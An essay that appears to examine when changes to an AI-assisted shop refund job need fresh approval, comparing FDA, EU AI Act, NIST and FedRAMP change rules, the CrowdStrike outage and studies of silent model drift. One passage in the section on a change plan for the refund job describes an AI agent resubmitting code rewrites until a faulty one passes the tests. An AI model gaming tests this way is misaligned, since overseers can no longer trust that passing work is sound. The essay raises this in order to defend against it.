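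The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July and now in force, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. The duties generally won't apply to systems already on the market by a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly.

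### The FDA test: could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness?

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. US regulations require a new 510(k) for a later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use.

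The word "could" matters because the manufacturer has to assess the change before releasing it, when nobody yet knows what it will do. A software change intended to make patients significantly safer probably needs a new 510(k) too, because it could significantly affect safety.

The FDA concedes that words like "significant" and "major" have sometimes led it and manufacturers to different interpretations. Its software guidance, which the FDA still lists as final, therefore breaks the test into smaller questions:

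1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? Does it create or alter a safeguard against such harm, or make one necessary?
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

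If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, the manufacturer can usually record its reasoning and proceed without a new submission. A yes to question 3 or 4 usually requires a new submission, although a manufacturer can add a redundant safeguard without one if the existing safeguards already work.

Question 2 differs sharply from a check on exact contents. Suppose the manager approved refunds under €50, but a bug has been letting through refunds of exactly €50. A contents check would void the approval as soon as someone fixed the bug. Under the FDA's approach, the fix needs no new approval because it restores the limit the manager approved.

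The guidance is advice and not law, and the manufacturer makes the initial decision itself. This gives it an incentive to find that a change is minor, as a new submission costs time and money and the changed device can't legally go on sale until the FDA clears it. The main counterweight is paperwork. Manufacturers have to review and document design changes even when no new 510(k) is necessary, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records. (The agency has since replaced the quality rules behind this duty. A note added to its companion guidance, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), describes the new requirements as substantially similar.)

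### The NIST test: does the change affect security or privacy?

The US government relies less on a single threshold for its own computer systems. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a control called CM-4, which requires an organisation to analyse a change for possible effects on security and privacy before making it. Analysts need the technical skill to understand the change. They look at how it might affect existing safeguards and suppliers, and whether it creates new privacy risks. Two optional additions call for testing the change in a separate environment first and checking afterwards that the affected safeguards still work.

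This analysis informs change control. Whether the senior official who authorised the whole system must decide again is a separate question. NIST's risk management framework defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Its examples include a new or upgraded operating system or application, a new hardware platform, and changes to the system's network services.

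A significant change doesn't automatically end the authorisation. NIST says it "may trigger" a review, and leaves reauthorisation to the official's discretion, within government policy. A separate reauthorisation is unnecessary if the organisation monitors the system continuously and the official gets enough information to manage the risk from changes. One may be needed if an event raises the risk above the level the organisation tolerates, or if the monitoring itself fails. Reauthorisation can be as limited as updating a few documents about a specific problem, or as thorough as the original authorisation. Either way, the official signs an updated decision and accepts the risk again.

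Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for a new approval when harm builds up slowly or is easy to undo. It works poorly for a job that sends money out at 02:00, unless the monitoring can also stop the payments.

### Trying the tests on the refund job

None of these tests legally applies to the refund job. It isn't a medical device or a US government system, and paying shop refunds isn't one of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk. The tests are still useful as questions if the shop replaces patient safety with what the job could harm, mainly the shop's money and its customers' privacy.

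**Change A, the log message,** resembles the FDA's logo example. It doesn't alter the job's purpose, and it normally doesn't touch a safeguard or expose data, so it needs no new approval under any of the tests. But the FDA also tells manufacturers to look for unintended effects. Suppose another program alerts the finance team whenever the words "payment failed" appear in the log. If the developer changes the message to "refund not completed", the alerts stop, and the developer has unknowingly disabled a safeguard. Before treating A as trivial, somebody should check whether any other program reads the log.

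**Change B, the limit of €500,** closely resembles an example in the FDA's guidance. A surgical robot has two sets of sensors that track its movements, and it stops if their readings differ by more than a set threshold. In the first version of the example, the manufacturer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, which lets the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. The manufacturer analyzes the new distance and finds that it is safe. The FDA still wants a new 510(k) because the change modifies a safeguard against serious harm.

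In the second version, the manufacturer again wants fewer false alarms but gets them by calculating the movement more accurately. The robot still stops within the distance the FDA cleared, so this change to the safeguard doesn't by itself require a new submission.

B is like the first version because the finance team has loosened a safeguard, the €50 limit. They may be right that the shop can afford unsupervised refunds of up to €500, but that is an argument to put to the manager, who still has to decide. A change like the second version would be fixing a job that had been counting postage twice and so sending some €45 claims to a person. After the fix, the job would pay more refunds unsupervised than before, but none larger than the manager accepted.

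Under the EU test, the result for B depends on how the manager's approval described the job. If the description was "pays refunds under €50", the limit is one of the conditions of use, and raising it changes the intended purpose. If the description was only "pays refunds", the purpose is arguably the same, and the shop would then have to ask whether B affects one of the requirements. It probably does, because human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and B removes the person from every claim between €50 and €500. Schnurr's example of the retailer with the lower shortlist cut-off suggests that people could dispute this, though.

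The NIST test is less helpful with B, because a refund limit has little to do with security or privacy except where fraud is concerned. NIST lets organisations choose their own triggers for a review, and its suggestions include new business requirements and "exceeding organizational thresholds". But the shop would have had to list the refund limit as a threshold beforehand.

The NIST test works best for **Change F, the bank details**. The job can now read sensitive data that it couldn't before, which plainly affects privacy. It doesn't matter much whether the job ever reads the data, since an intruder who took over the job could. The job's safeguards may have been adequate for order histories but not for bank accounts.

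The EU test applies less directly to F, because the job still pays refunds and its purpose hasn't changed. For it to cover F, the shop would have to reason that the new data affects a requirement such as security. Schnurr lists extra data sources among the changes that may alter a system's risks. Under the FDA's questions, F creates a new risk of serious harm, and the shop would have to show that existing safeguards already control it. "Serious harm" is adapted to refunds here, since the FDA means injuries that need medical treatment, or worse.

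All three tests can lead to a new approval for B and F and to none for an ordinary A, but for different reasons, and each has a weakness. The EU test depends on how well somebody described the purpose. The FDA test depends on recognising which parts of the system are safeguards. The NIST test can miss a purely financial loss. The shop could cover most of these cases by asking for a new approval whenever a change alters the written purpose or a written limit, weakens a safeguard, or gives the job access to new data. That rule is short enough for a developer to remember, though it would still leave E to judgement.

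Developers often put several changes into one release, which can hide a material one. The FDA expects manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. It lets them make the minor changes immediately if those work independently of the change that needs a submission. Likewise, if a developer submits A and B together, the shop can release the new log message that night and leave the limit at €50 until the manager has decided.

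### When small changes add up

Suppose that instead of asking for €500, the finance team raises the limit by 10%, from €50 to €55, and a few weeks later by another 10%. The shop requires the manager's approval for any rise of more than 25%. Each rise is well below that, so nobody asks the manager.

After n rises the limit is €50 × 1.1ⁿ. The table shows what happens.

| Number of rises | Limit | Increase on the previous limit | Increase on the approved €50 |
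|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €55.00 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | €66.55 | 10% | 33% |
| 8 | €107.18 | 10% | 114% |
| 16 | €229.75 | 10% | 359% |
| 25 | €541.74 | 10% | 983% |

After 25 rises, the limit is above €500, and raising it to €500 in one step would have needed approval. The last rise adds about €49, nearly as much as the original limit, but it still counts as a 10% increase.

The rule fails because it compares each version with the previous one. If the shop instead compares each version with the approved baseline, the third increase puts the limit 33% above €50 and goes to the manager.

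The FDA's guidance takes the second approach. Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it should compare the result with the device in its most recently cleared 510(k), not with the previous version. It has to document each change, but should make a new submission only when the cumulative effect crosses the threshold. The EU definition is similar, since it refers to what the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment. Schnurr describes the EU framework as built around comparison with an assessed baseline, and notes that it fits poorly where no assessment has been done.

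Ordinary code review instead compares each change with the previous version, so the reviewer of the last rise sees 492.49 become 541.74 and has no particular reason to remember 50. GitHub's draft check on AI workflows has a similar weakness, because a new secret normally becomes part of the baseline once someone commits the lock file. This is easy to fix for code because Git keeps the old versions. The shop can store the hash of the commit the manager approved and also show reviewers the difference from that commit.

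Some drift won't show up in any single setting. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers and allows each of them ten automatic refunds a year, with a limit of €50 per refund. The most it could pay out in a year is about €5 million. If the limit, the number of refunds per customer and the number of customers each rise by 10%, that maximum rises by 33%, to about €6.7 million. Every setting is still within the 25% rule, even when compared with the baseline, so the shop also needs to apply the rule to the total it could lose.

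Other changes have no number attached. A developer might adjust the language model's instructions every few weeks, making it slightly more generous to loyal customers or less strict about receipts. The shop could keep 1,000 refund requests from March, along with the decisions the manager was happy with, and run every new version on them. If each version decides ten requests differently from the one before, each update changes only 1% of decisions, but after 25 versions as many as 250 decisions could differ from those made in March.

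Measuring against the baseline doesn't fully stop drift, because each new approval creates a new baseline. If the manager accepts €66.55, the next request comes three rises later, at €88.58, which is again a 33% increase. A manager who agrees to all eight requests over 25 rises ends up with the same €541.74. This is still better than never being asked, since the manager has eight chances to refuse. But each request looks much like the last, which makes it easy to keep agreeing.

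The FDA's guidance has a partial answer. A new 510(k) should describe other relevant changes since the last clearance, including those that didn't need their own submission, so that the agency sees more than the latest change. But the reviewer still sees changes only as far back as the last clearance. The shop could go further by putting the original €50 limit at the top of every request, next to the current and proposed limits. It could also set a fixed ceiling of, say, €100, and require a full review of the job before the limit goes above it. With 10% rises, the eighth would require that review.

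NIST's approach adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on measuring changes. Organisations have to update authorisations at a frequency they set themselves, and an official who relies on continuous monitoring still has to review the risk at set intervals. If the manager had to review the refund job every six months, someone would eventually ask why the limit was no longer €50, even if the shop's rule about percentages was badly designed.

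## Can changes be approved before they are made?

Even with a good rule for deciding which changes are material, the developers have to go back to the manager for every material change. If they expect to update libraries every month and speed up the payment code now and then, they could ask in advance for permission to do both. The manager would be approving code that nobody has written yet, so the developers have to state in the request what may change and how the shop will check the result.

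### The FDA's change plans

Medical device manufacturers can already get changes approved in advance. They submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA together with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, they can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. US law has provided for this since December 2022, and the FDA explains what a plan for AI software should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

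The FDA first finalized this guidance in December 2024. The August 2025 reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the reissue and describes the same three parts and six worked examples that appear in the earlier text.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA's 2024 text recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states the reason for each change, how often to expect updates, and whether software or a person will make them. If devices in different hospitals will change in different ways, the plan has to explain which local conditions justify that.

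The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. Developers must not have access to the test data, because they could tune a model to the test cases without improving it on any others. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which should catch slow drift like that which took the refund limit from €50 to €541.74.

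In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. For instance, retraining a model to raise fewer alarms and letting it accept input from a noisier sensor might each be safe alone, but together they could cause it to miss emergencies.

A plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type to improve performance, supporting another make of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of existing patients. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The FDA will also consider plans that let software update the model automatically, though Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that AI devices on the US market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't adapt by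 themselves.

### An example from intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that the model's sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

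The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a drop of at most three percentage points. The retrained model detects 89% in testing. If the test included only 200 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 93%, so the manufacturer hasn't shown that it is above the 87% minimum. With the same result on 2,000 episodes, the range is about 87.6% to 90.4%, and the model passes. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases it without going back to the FDA.

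In a second version of the example, the retrained model is no worse than the old one at anything the plan measures, and it can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but it needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

### When a change doesn't fit the plan

If a change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer decides in the usual way whether it needs a new submission. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer can't follow the agreed method, it will probably need one. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but the change falls outside the plan only because the results have to be judged against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

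If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A device that departs from its authorised plan is generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. But a manufacturer doesn't have to use its plan.

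Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. The FDA recommends including a copy of the new plan that marks its differences from the old one, and intends to focus on what has changed most. The submission should also summarise the changes already made under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate.

As a further safeguard, when a manufacturer's 510(k) compares a new device with an older one that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. The manufacturer can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

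### Learning systems and standard changes

The EU's AI Act has a narrower exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, on the European Commission's website, adds that the assessment must have covered the changes, and describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation.

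A retailer whose staff retrain its recruitment system once a year might therefore not qualify, and would then have to argue that the provider had foreseen the retraining. The FDA's plans cover both automatic and manual updates. They must also include pass marks and a commitment to leave out changes that fail, neither of which Article 43(4) mentions.

IT departments' standard changes depend on a track record, as do Stanford's criteria. That works well for library updates, which happen every month, but badly for rewrites meant to make the code faster, because five successful rewrites are weak evidence that the sixth will succeed. A plan like the FDA's could cover both, because the evidence comes from testing the new version itself.

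### FedRAMP: notice instead of approval

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that its agencies use, now lets providers make most significant changes without asking first. Providers previously had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes by type. They become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for services that are already certified, with a grace period after that.

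| Type of change | Example | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Routine patching of libraries | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | A library update with known breaking changes (ones that can stop existing code from working) | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that affects government customers' data in a different way | Give notice at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before, then after finishing and after checking the result |
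| Change of certification class | The service moves to a different class | Get a new assessment |

Only the last type always needs a new assessment. The provider should also bring in an outside assessor before a transformative change if some security decisions need human judgement. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change first, then send the notices and complete the assessment. FedRAMP can also require a particular provider to get advance approval, such as under a formal plan to correct earlier problems.

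An earlier pilot version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, explained that officials who authorise a cloud service should take into account the risk that its provider will keep changing it. Their authorisation therefore includes accepting future changes, though without the list of specific changes that the FDA expects. Someone at the provider still decides, because each notice must name the person who approved the change and include an analysis of its impact.

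Notice before a change gives an agency time to object or stop using the service, while notice afterwards mainly helps it find and repair damage. If the refund job followed these rules, the AI agent's rewrite would probably be an adaptive change, and the job could run about 14 times before the notice was due. Notice after the fact is fine for a change that is easy to reverse, but refunds can be hard to get back from customers.

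### A plan for the refund job

Suppose that each night the refund job receives about 120 requests under €50 and pays out about €3,000. On 2 March, the manager could have approved the following plan along with the job.

1. Developers may update the libraries the job already uses, up to twice a month. They or an AI agent may rewrite the payment code to make it faster, up to once every two months. The plan doesn't cover any other change, including changes to the €50 limit, the language model, the job's access to data, the tests or the plan itself.
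2. **Replay test.** The finance team keeps 2,000 past requests, along with the language model's reading of each one, where neither the developers nor the agent can see them. The new version must make exactly the same payments as the March version.
3. **Limit test.** The new version receives claims for €49.99, €50 and €50.01, and then the €49.99 claim a second time. It must pay €49.99 once and send the €50 and €50.01 claims to a person.
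4. **Access test.** The new version runs in a sealed copy of the shop's systems. It fails if it tries to reach any data or internet address that the March version didn't use.
5. **Speed test.** A library update may make the job at most 10% slower than the March version. A rewrite must make it at least 20% faster than the current version, since otherwise it isn't worth the risk.
6. For the first three nights, the new version handles a tenth of the requests and can pay out at most €450 a night. After that, the whole job can pay out at most €4,500 a night.
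7. The previous version stays installed. A separate program checks each payment before it goes out and blocks any that is €50 or more, repeats an earlier payment or would exceed the nightly cap. It then switches the job back to the previous version and alerts the manager.
8. A version that fails any test doesn't run. After three failed attempts at the same change, the developers have to ask the manager.
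9. The plan expires on 2 September or after twelve releases, whichever comes first.

In an FDA example similar to the speed rewrite, a manufacturer may speed up software that finds possible cancers in images, as long as its accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The manufacturer makes the software 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so it needs no new submission. The refund plan can be stricter because both versions work from the same saved readings, so their payments should match to the cent.

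A new version can get a perfect score on the replay test and still make mistakes later. If it gets a fraction p of requests wrong, the chance that it gets 2,000 randomly chosen ones right is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 0.15%. At that rate, there would be roughly one mistake every five or six nights, or 33 by September. If each costs the shop less than €50, the total is under €1,650. The manager can reasonably accept that risk, as long as future requests resemble past ones.

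The limit of three attempts is needed because an AI agent can keep submitting rewrites until one passes. Suppose a faulty rewrite has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the agent submits 20 faulty rewrites, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. With three attempts, it is 14%. For a related reason, the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

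The FDA asks in its guidance whether a manufacturer will have a plan for undoing an update. For a payment system, the nightly caps probably matter more, because restoring the old version doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out.

### Does a broad plan approve anything?

By September, every line of the payment code might be different, and the manager might not have read any of it. You could argue that the manager never approved the job that is now running, only a procedure for replacing the old one, and that whoever wrote the tests made the real decisions. This objection is especially strong if the plan says something like "developers may make any improvement that passes the tests", which would allow the finance team's €500 limit if somebody updated the tests to match.

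The FDA's advice to keep plans short and specific suggests it sees this danger too. It also thinks most changes to a device's stated medical uses would be too difficult to assess in advance.

Defenders of advance approval usually argue that limits, tests and an expiry date give the approval specific content. If the manager had a purpose and limits in mind, the plan requires every new version to keep to them. In that respect, the plan may reflect the manager's decision better than an approval tied to a hash of the March code.

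FedRAMP's own defence of its notice process is weaker, because a provider can manage a change carefully and still end up with a service that an agency would never have agreed to. In February, FedRAMP (2026) argued that the process "doesn't just open the door for random change", since it still requires strict change management and careful communication.

I'd rely most on the limits, because they still work when the tests miss something. If a rewrite has a fault that appears only on 29 February, the replay test may well miss it, but the separate program will still block any payment of €50 or more and stop the job at €4,500. However, the limits cover only the harms that somebody thought to cap. A rewrite that copied customers' names into the job's log would pass every test in the plan, because the March version already used the log.

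Tests add more when there is a right answer to compare with. Library updates and speed rewrites have one, because the job should pay exactly what it paid before. Testing is harder for software whose answers are meant to vary. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that these devices can give different outputs for similar inputs and that testing every conceivable input isn't practical. The agency explores assessing them more like human clinicians, first with benchmarks of knowledge and safety and then with evidence from realistic clinical conditions. The discussion paper isn't guidance, but it suggests that a plan for changing the language model's instructions would need much narrower limits than a plan for speeding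 up the payment job.

An expiry date helps only if the manager looks at the job again before renewing the plan. The FDA's 2024 text doesn't set a general expiry date for plans, so a manufacturer could keep using the same plan for years if it never needed another submission.

So the reply mostly works for the refund plan, but fails for a plan that allows any improvement. Before signing, the manager could ask the developers to name some tempting changes that the plan would stop. For the refund plan, they could name changing the €500 limit or the access to bank details. They could also name switching to a new language model, but the supplier makes that switch, and the tests would run only if the shop were releasing something that day.

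## Does the approval hold if the code stays the same but something else changes?

The plan for the refund job offers little protection against change D, the supplier's switch to a new model under the same name. Even if the shop releases something that day, the replay test won't detect the new model, because it uses the old model's saved readings. On the night of the switch, the code is still what the manager accepted, but the job may read refund requests differently.

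The model is one of several things outside the job's code that affect what the job does. The table gives an invented example of how each could change without anyone at the shop noticing.

| What the job depends on | How it could change unnoticed | How to fix it in place or detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | Ask for a dated version; test the live model on saved requests |
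| Prompt (the instructions sent to the model) | Someone edits the text on an admin page | Store the prompt with the code and include it in the hash |
| Settings | Someone raises the limit in a database | Compare the settings with the approved ones before each run |
| Data | The price list switches from prices with tax to prices without | Check totals and typical values; keep dated copies |
| Libraries | The job installs the newest release each night | List the exact releases and their hashes |
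| Connected systems | The payment service starts repeating failed payments, so some customers get two refunds | Agree on advance notice with the owner; send test payments |
| People it serves | The shop opens in Britain, and requests arrive in pounds | Compare each night's mix of requests with March's |

The shop can freeze the prompt, the settings and the libraries because it holds the files. It has to watch for changes in its customers and in a payment service that another company runs, since it can't freeze those. It has partial control over the model.

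### Dated versions and names that can move

Suppliers offer some models under a dated name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The date identifies one version, and customers expect the supplier to keep serving that version under that name. A supplier can also offer a general name and later point it at a newer model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the name researchers used to access ChatGPT-5 as a general name of this kind.

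If the refund job specifies a general model name, the supplier can make change D without doing anything unusual. If it specifies a dated version, someone at the shop has to edit the name before the job can use the new model. That edit changes the hash, so a check on exact contents would stop the job until someone approved the new version. Using a dated version takes some extra work, since suppliers eventually retire old versions and the shop then has to test a replacement before the deadline.

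The software around a model can change even if the model's name stays the same, though. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model whose fixed name has no date in it. Huang reports that Anthropic's documentation allows for changes in the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and controls how the model picks its words. According to the documentation, these changes produce "minor differences".

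### How often does behaviour change behind the same name?

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a provider offers a particular model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some providers return these probabilities with the reply. The team sent the letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the probabilities.

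Even an unchanged model returns slightly different figures each time, partly because it processes each request in a batch with other customers'. The team therefore compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and counted only jumps far larger than the endpoint's usual fluctuation. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a steady rate, a process with a six-month approval has about a 35% chance of at least one change in that time.

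The rate of suspected changes varied a lot between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. The OpenAI endpoints had only 6.9 years of observation between them, so their true rate could still be about 0.4 a year. Nearly all the suspected changes affected models that their developers have published for any company to host. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the team asked providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

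Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used a method that doesn't need the probabilities. They looked for prompts to which a model gave each of two replies about equally often. After even a tiny change, the model usually gives the same reply every time. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of these. On 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This is almost exactly change D, and it happened even though the requested name included a version number. Together AI announced the redirect, but a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

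These methods show that something changed, but not whether a customer would care. Other researchers have measured behaviour directly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the results of SpiralBench, a test of how chatbots behave in long conversations, with its own run of the test about two months later under the same model name. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and roughly ten times as much positive as negative in October. The older ChatGPT-4o scored much the same in both runs, so the reversal is less likely to be due to differences in how the two teams tested.

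Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about moral dilemmas in June 2026 and again in August, using the same model name and matched prompts. The effect of the options' printed order on the model's answers fell by about half. The size of that fall is uncertain because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but larger comparisons found a similar fall. The effect of asking whether the model would "approve" or "oppose" was identical to three decimal places, so a company that tracked only this measure would have concluded that nothing had changed. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about animals that it had answered before. Huang found no notice of these changes and couldn't tell what had caused them.

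The evidence that a dated model changed is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate AI agents. The effect it was measuring averaged 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but the zeros could also mean there was a fault in the measurement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored the same dated version from June to December 2025 and detected no change. For the refund job, a dated version is still clearly better than a general name, but the shop should test it from time to time.

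### Settings, content files and the CrowdStrike outage

Settings ought to be easier to control than a supplier's model, because the organisation usually changes them itself. But organisations often check settings less carefully than code. This is partly why an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's software includes a program called the sensor, which runs on each customer's computer. The sensor reads content files, which contain rules for spotting suspicious activity. CrowdStrike describes these files as configuration data and can send out new ones without changing the sensor's code.

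According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields in February 2024, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because the tests and the first live rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific match in that field. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

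The update went through weaker checks than a new version of the sensor would have. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), new sensor versions went through automated and manual tests. The company then installed them on its own computers, released them to early adopters and then offered them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. New content files instead went through an automated validator, which in this case relied on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* also reports that content updates hadn't received the same internal tests and reviews as software.

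CrowdStrike says it released the July rules based on a stress test from 5 March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier rules. None of the four earlier releases of this type had used the 21st field, so they were not evidence of how a rule using it would behave. Their number alone might still have been enough for a standard change at Stanford.

Microsoft's certification didn't help either. CrowdStrike has each new sensor version certified for Windows, but those tests use the content files current at the time, so a later file can change what a certified sensor does.

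CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed. Its root-cause report lists what it changed afterwards:

- **Tests.** CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, where it had previously relied on stress-testing one example of each type. Its tests for each rule type also try a specific match in every field.
- **Technical checks.** Its build tools now compare the number of fields with the number of values. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.
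- **Gradual release.** New rules go to a small group of computers first and then to larger groups, with time to look at the results in between.
- **Customer control.** Customers can choose when and where they receive new content.

The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and began an independent review of its process from development to release.

The refund shop would make the same mistake if its developers reviewed every line of payment code while the finance team could change the €50 limit on a web page without review. It makes more sense to base the checks on how much damage a change can do. A gradual release is especially useful for settings because it can catch problems nobody thought to test for.

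### When the supplier or another system changes

In Schnurr's hiring example, the retailer's personnel department can change who gets shortlisted just by adjusting the scoring weights. Suppose one applicant scores 80 on a skills test and 40 for experience, and another scores 60 and 90. If the test counts for 80% of the total, their totals are 72 and 66, so a cut-off of 70 keeps only the first. If the department reduces the test's weight to 60%, their totals are 64 and 72, and only the second is shortlisted. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would let both through.

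In another version of the example, the vendor replaces the hiring system's language model with a newer one, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Schnurr doesn't think the AI Act makes clear whether this is a substantial modification. The answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement or the Act's exception for systems that continue to learn applies. This gives providers a reason to describe the original system broadly, so that fewer later changes need a new assessment.

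The retailer may not find out that the vendor has changed the model. Schnurr notes that the Act largely doesn't specify how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. A third party that modifies a system doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell its original provider, and it isn't clear how far providers must monitor what customers do with their systems. The retailer would be safer with a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

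Schnurr's other example is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

1. One gives each patient a risk score before surgery.
2. Another uses that score when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give.
3. A ward alarm watches patients afterwards. It goes off sooner for patients with a high score and later for those with a low one, to reduce false alarms.
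4. The last helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from the alarm's estimate of who is getting worse.

The vendor of the risk score then retrains it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan agreed in advance covers this, so the update is probably not a substantial modification.

Suppose the new score correctly moves 30 elderly patients from high risk to low risk. The ward alarm now waits longer before going off for these patients. Its vendor chose that delay for patients rated low risk under the old score, who were mostly younger, so it may be too long for a frail 80-year-old. The bed system might then suggest sending one of them home too early. Neither the alarm nor the bed system has changed, and the new score is more accurate than the old one.

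Schnurr concludes that the risks of the whole arrangement can change even if no single system has undergone a substantial modification. The law doesn't make clear where the modification would then be or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital. The hospital seems best placed to catch the problem because only it sees all four systems. Before switching over, it could run the new score alongside the old one for a few weeks, count the patients who change category, and ask the alarm's vendor to check the delays.

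The paper recommends that EU guidance leave routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. As a possible safeguard, it suggests reviewing periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules on updates. The hospital example is a good argument against exempting an update just because it is routine.

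### Should any change in behaviour end an approval?

AI systems behave slightly differently all the time, which is a problem for a rule that ties approval to results rather than components. Under that rule, the manager approved a job that behaved in a certain way, so if it behaves differently, nobody has approved it.

Huang gave the same models identical prompts days or weeks apart. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. Luna's average position on the dilemmas hardly changed, so the individual differences mostly cancelled out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in an older study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

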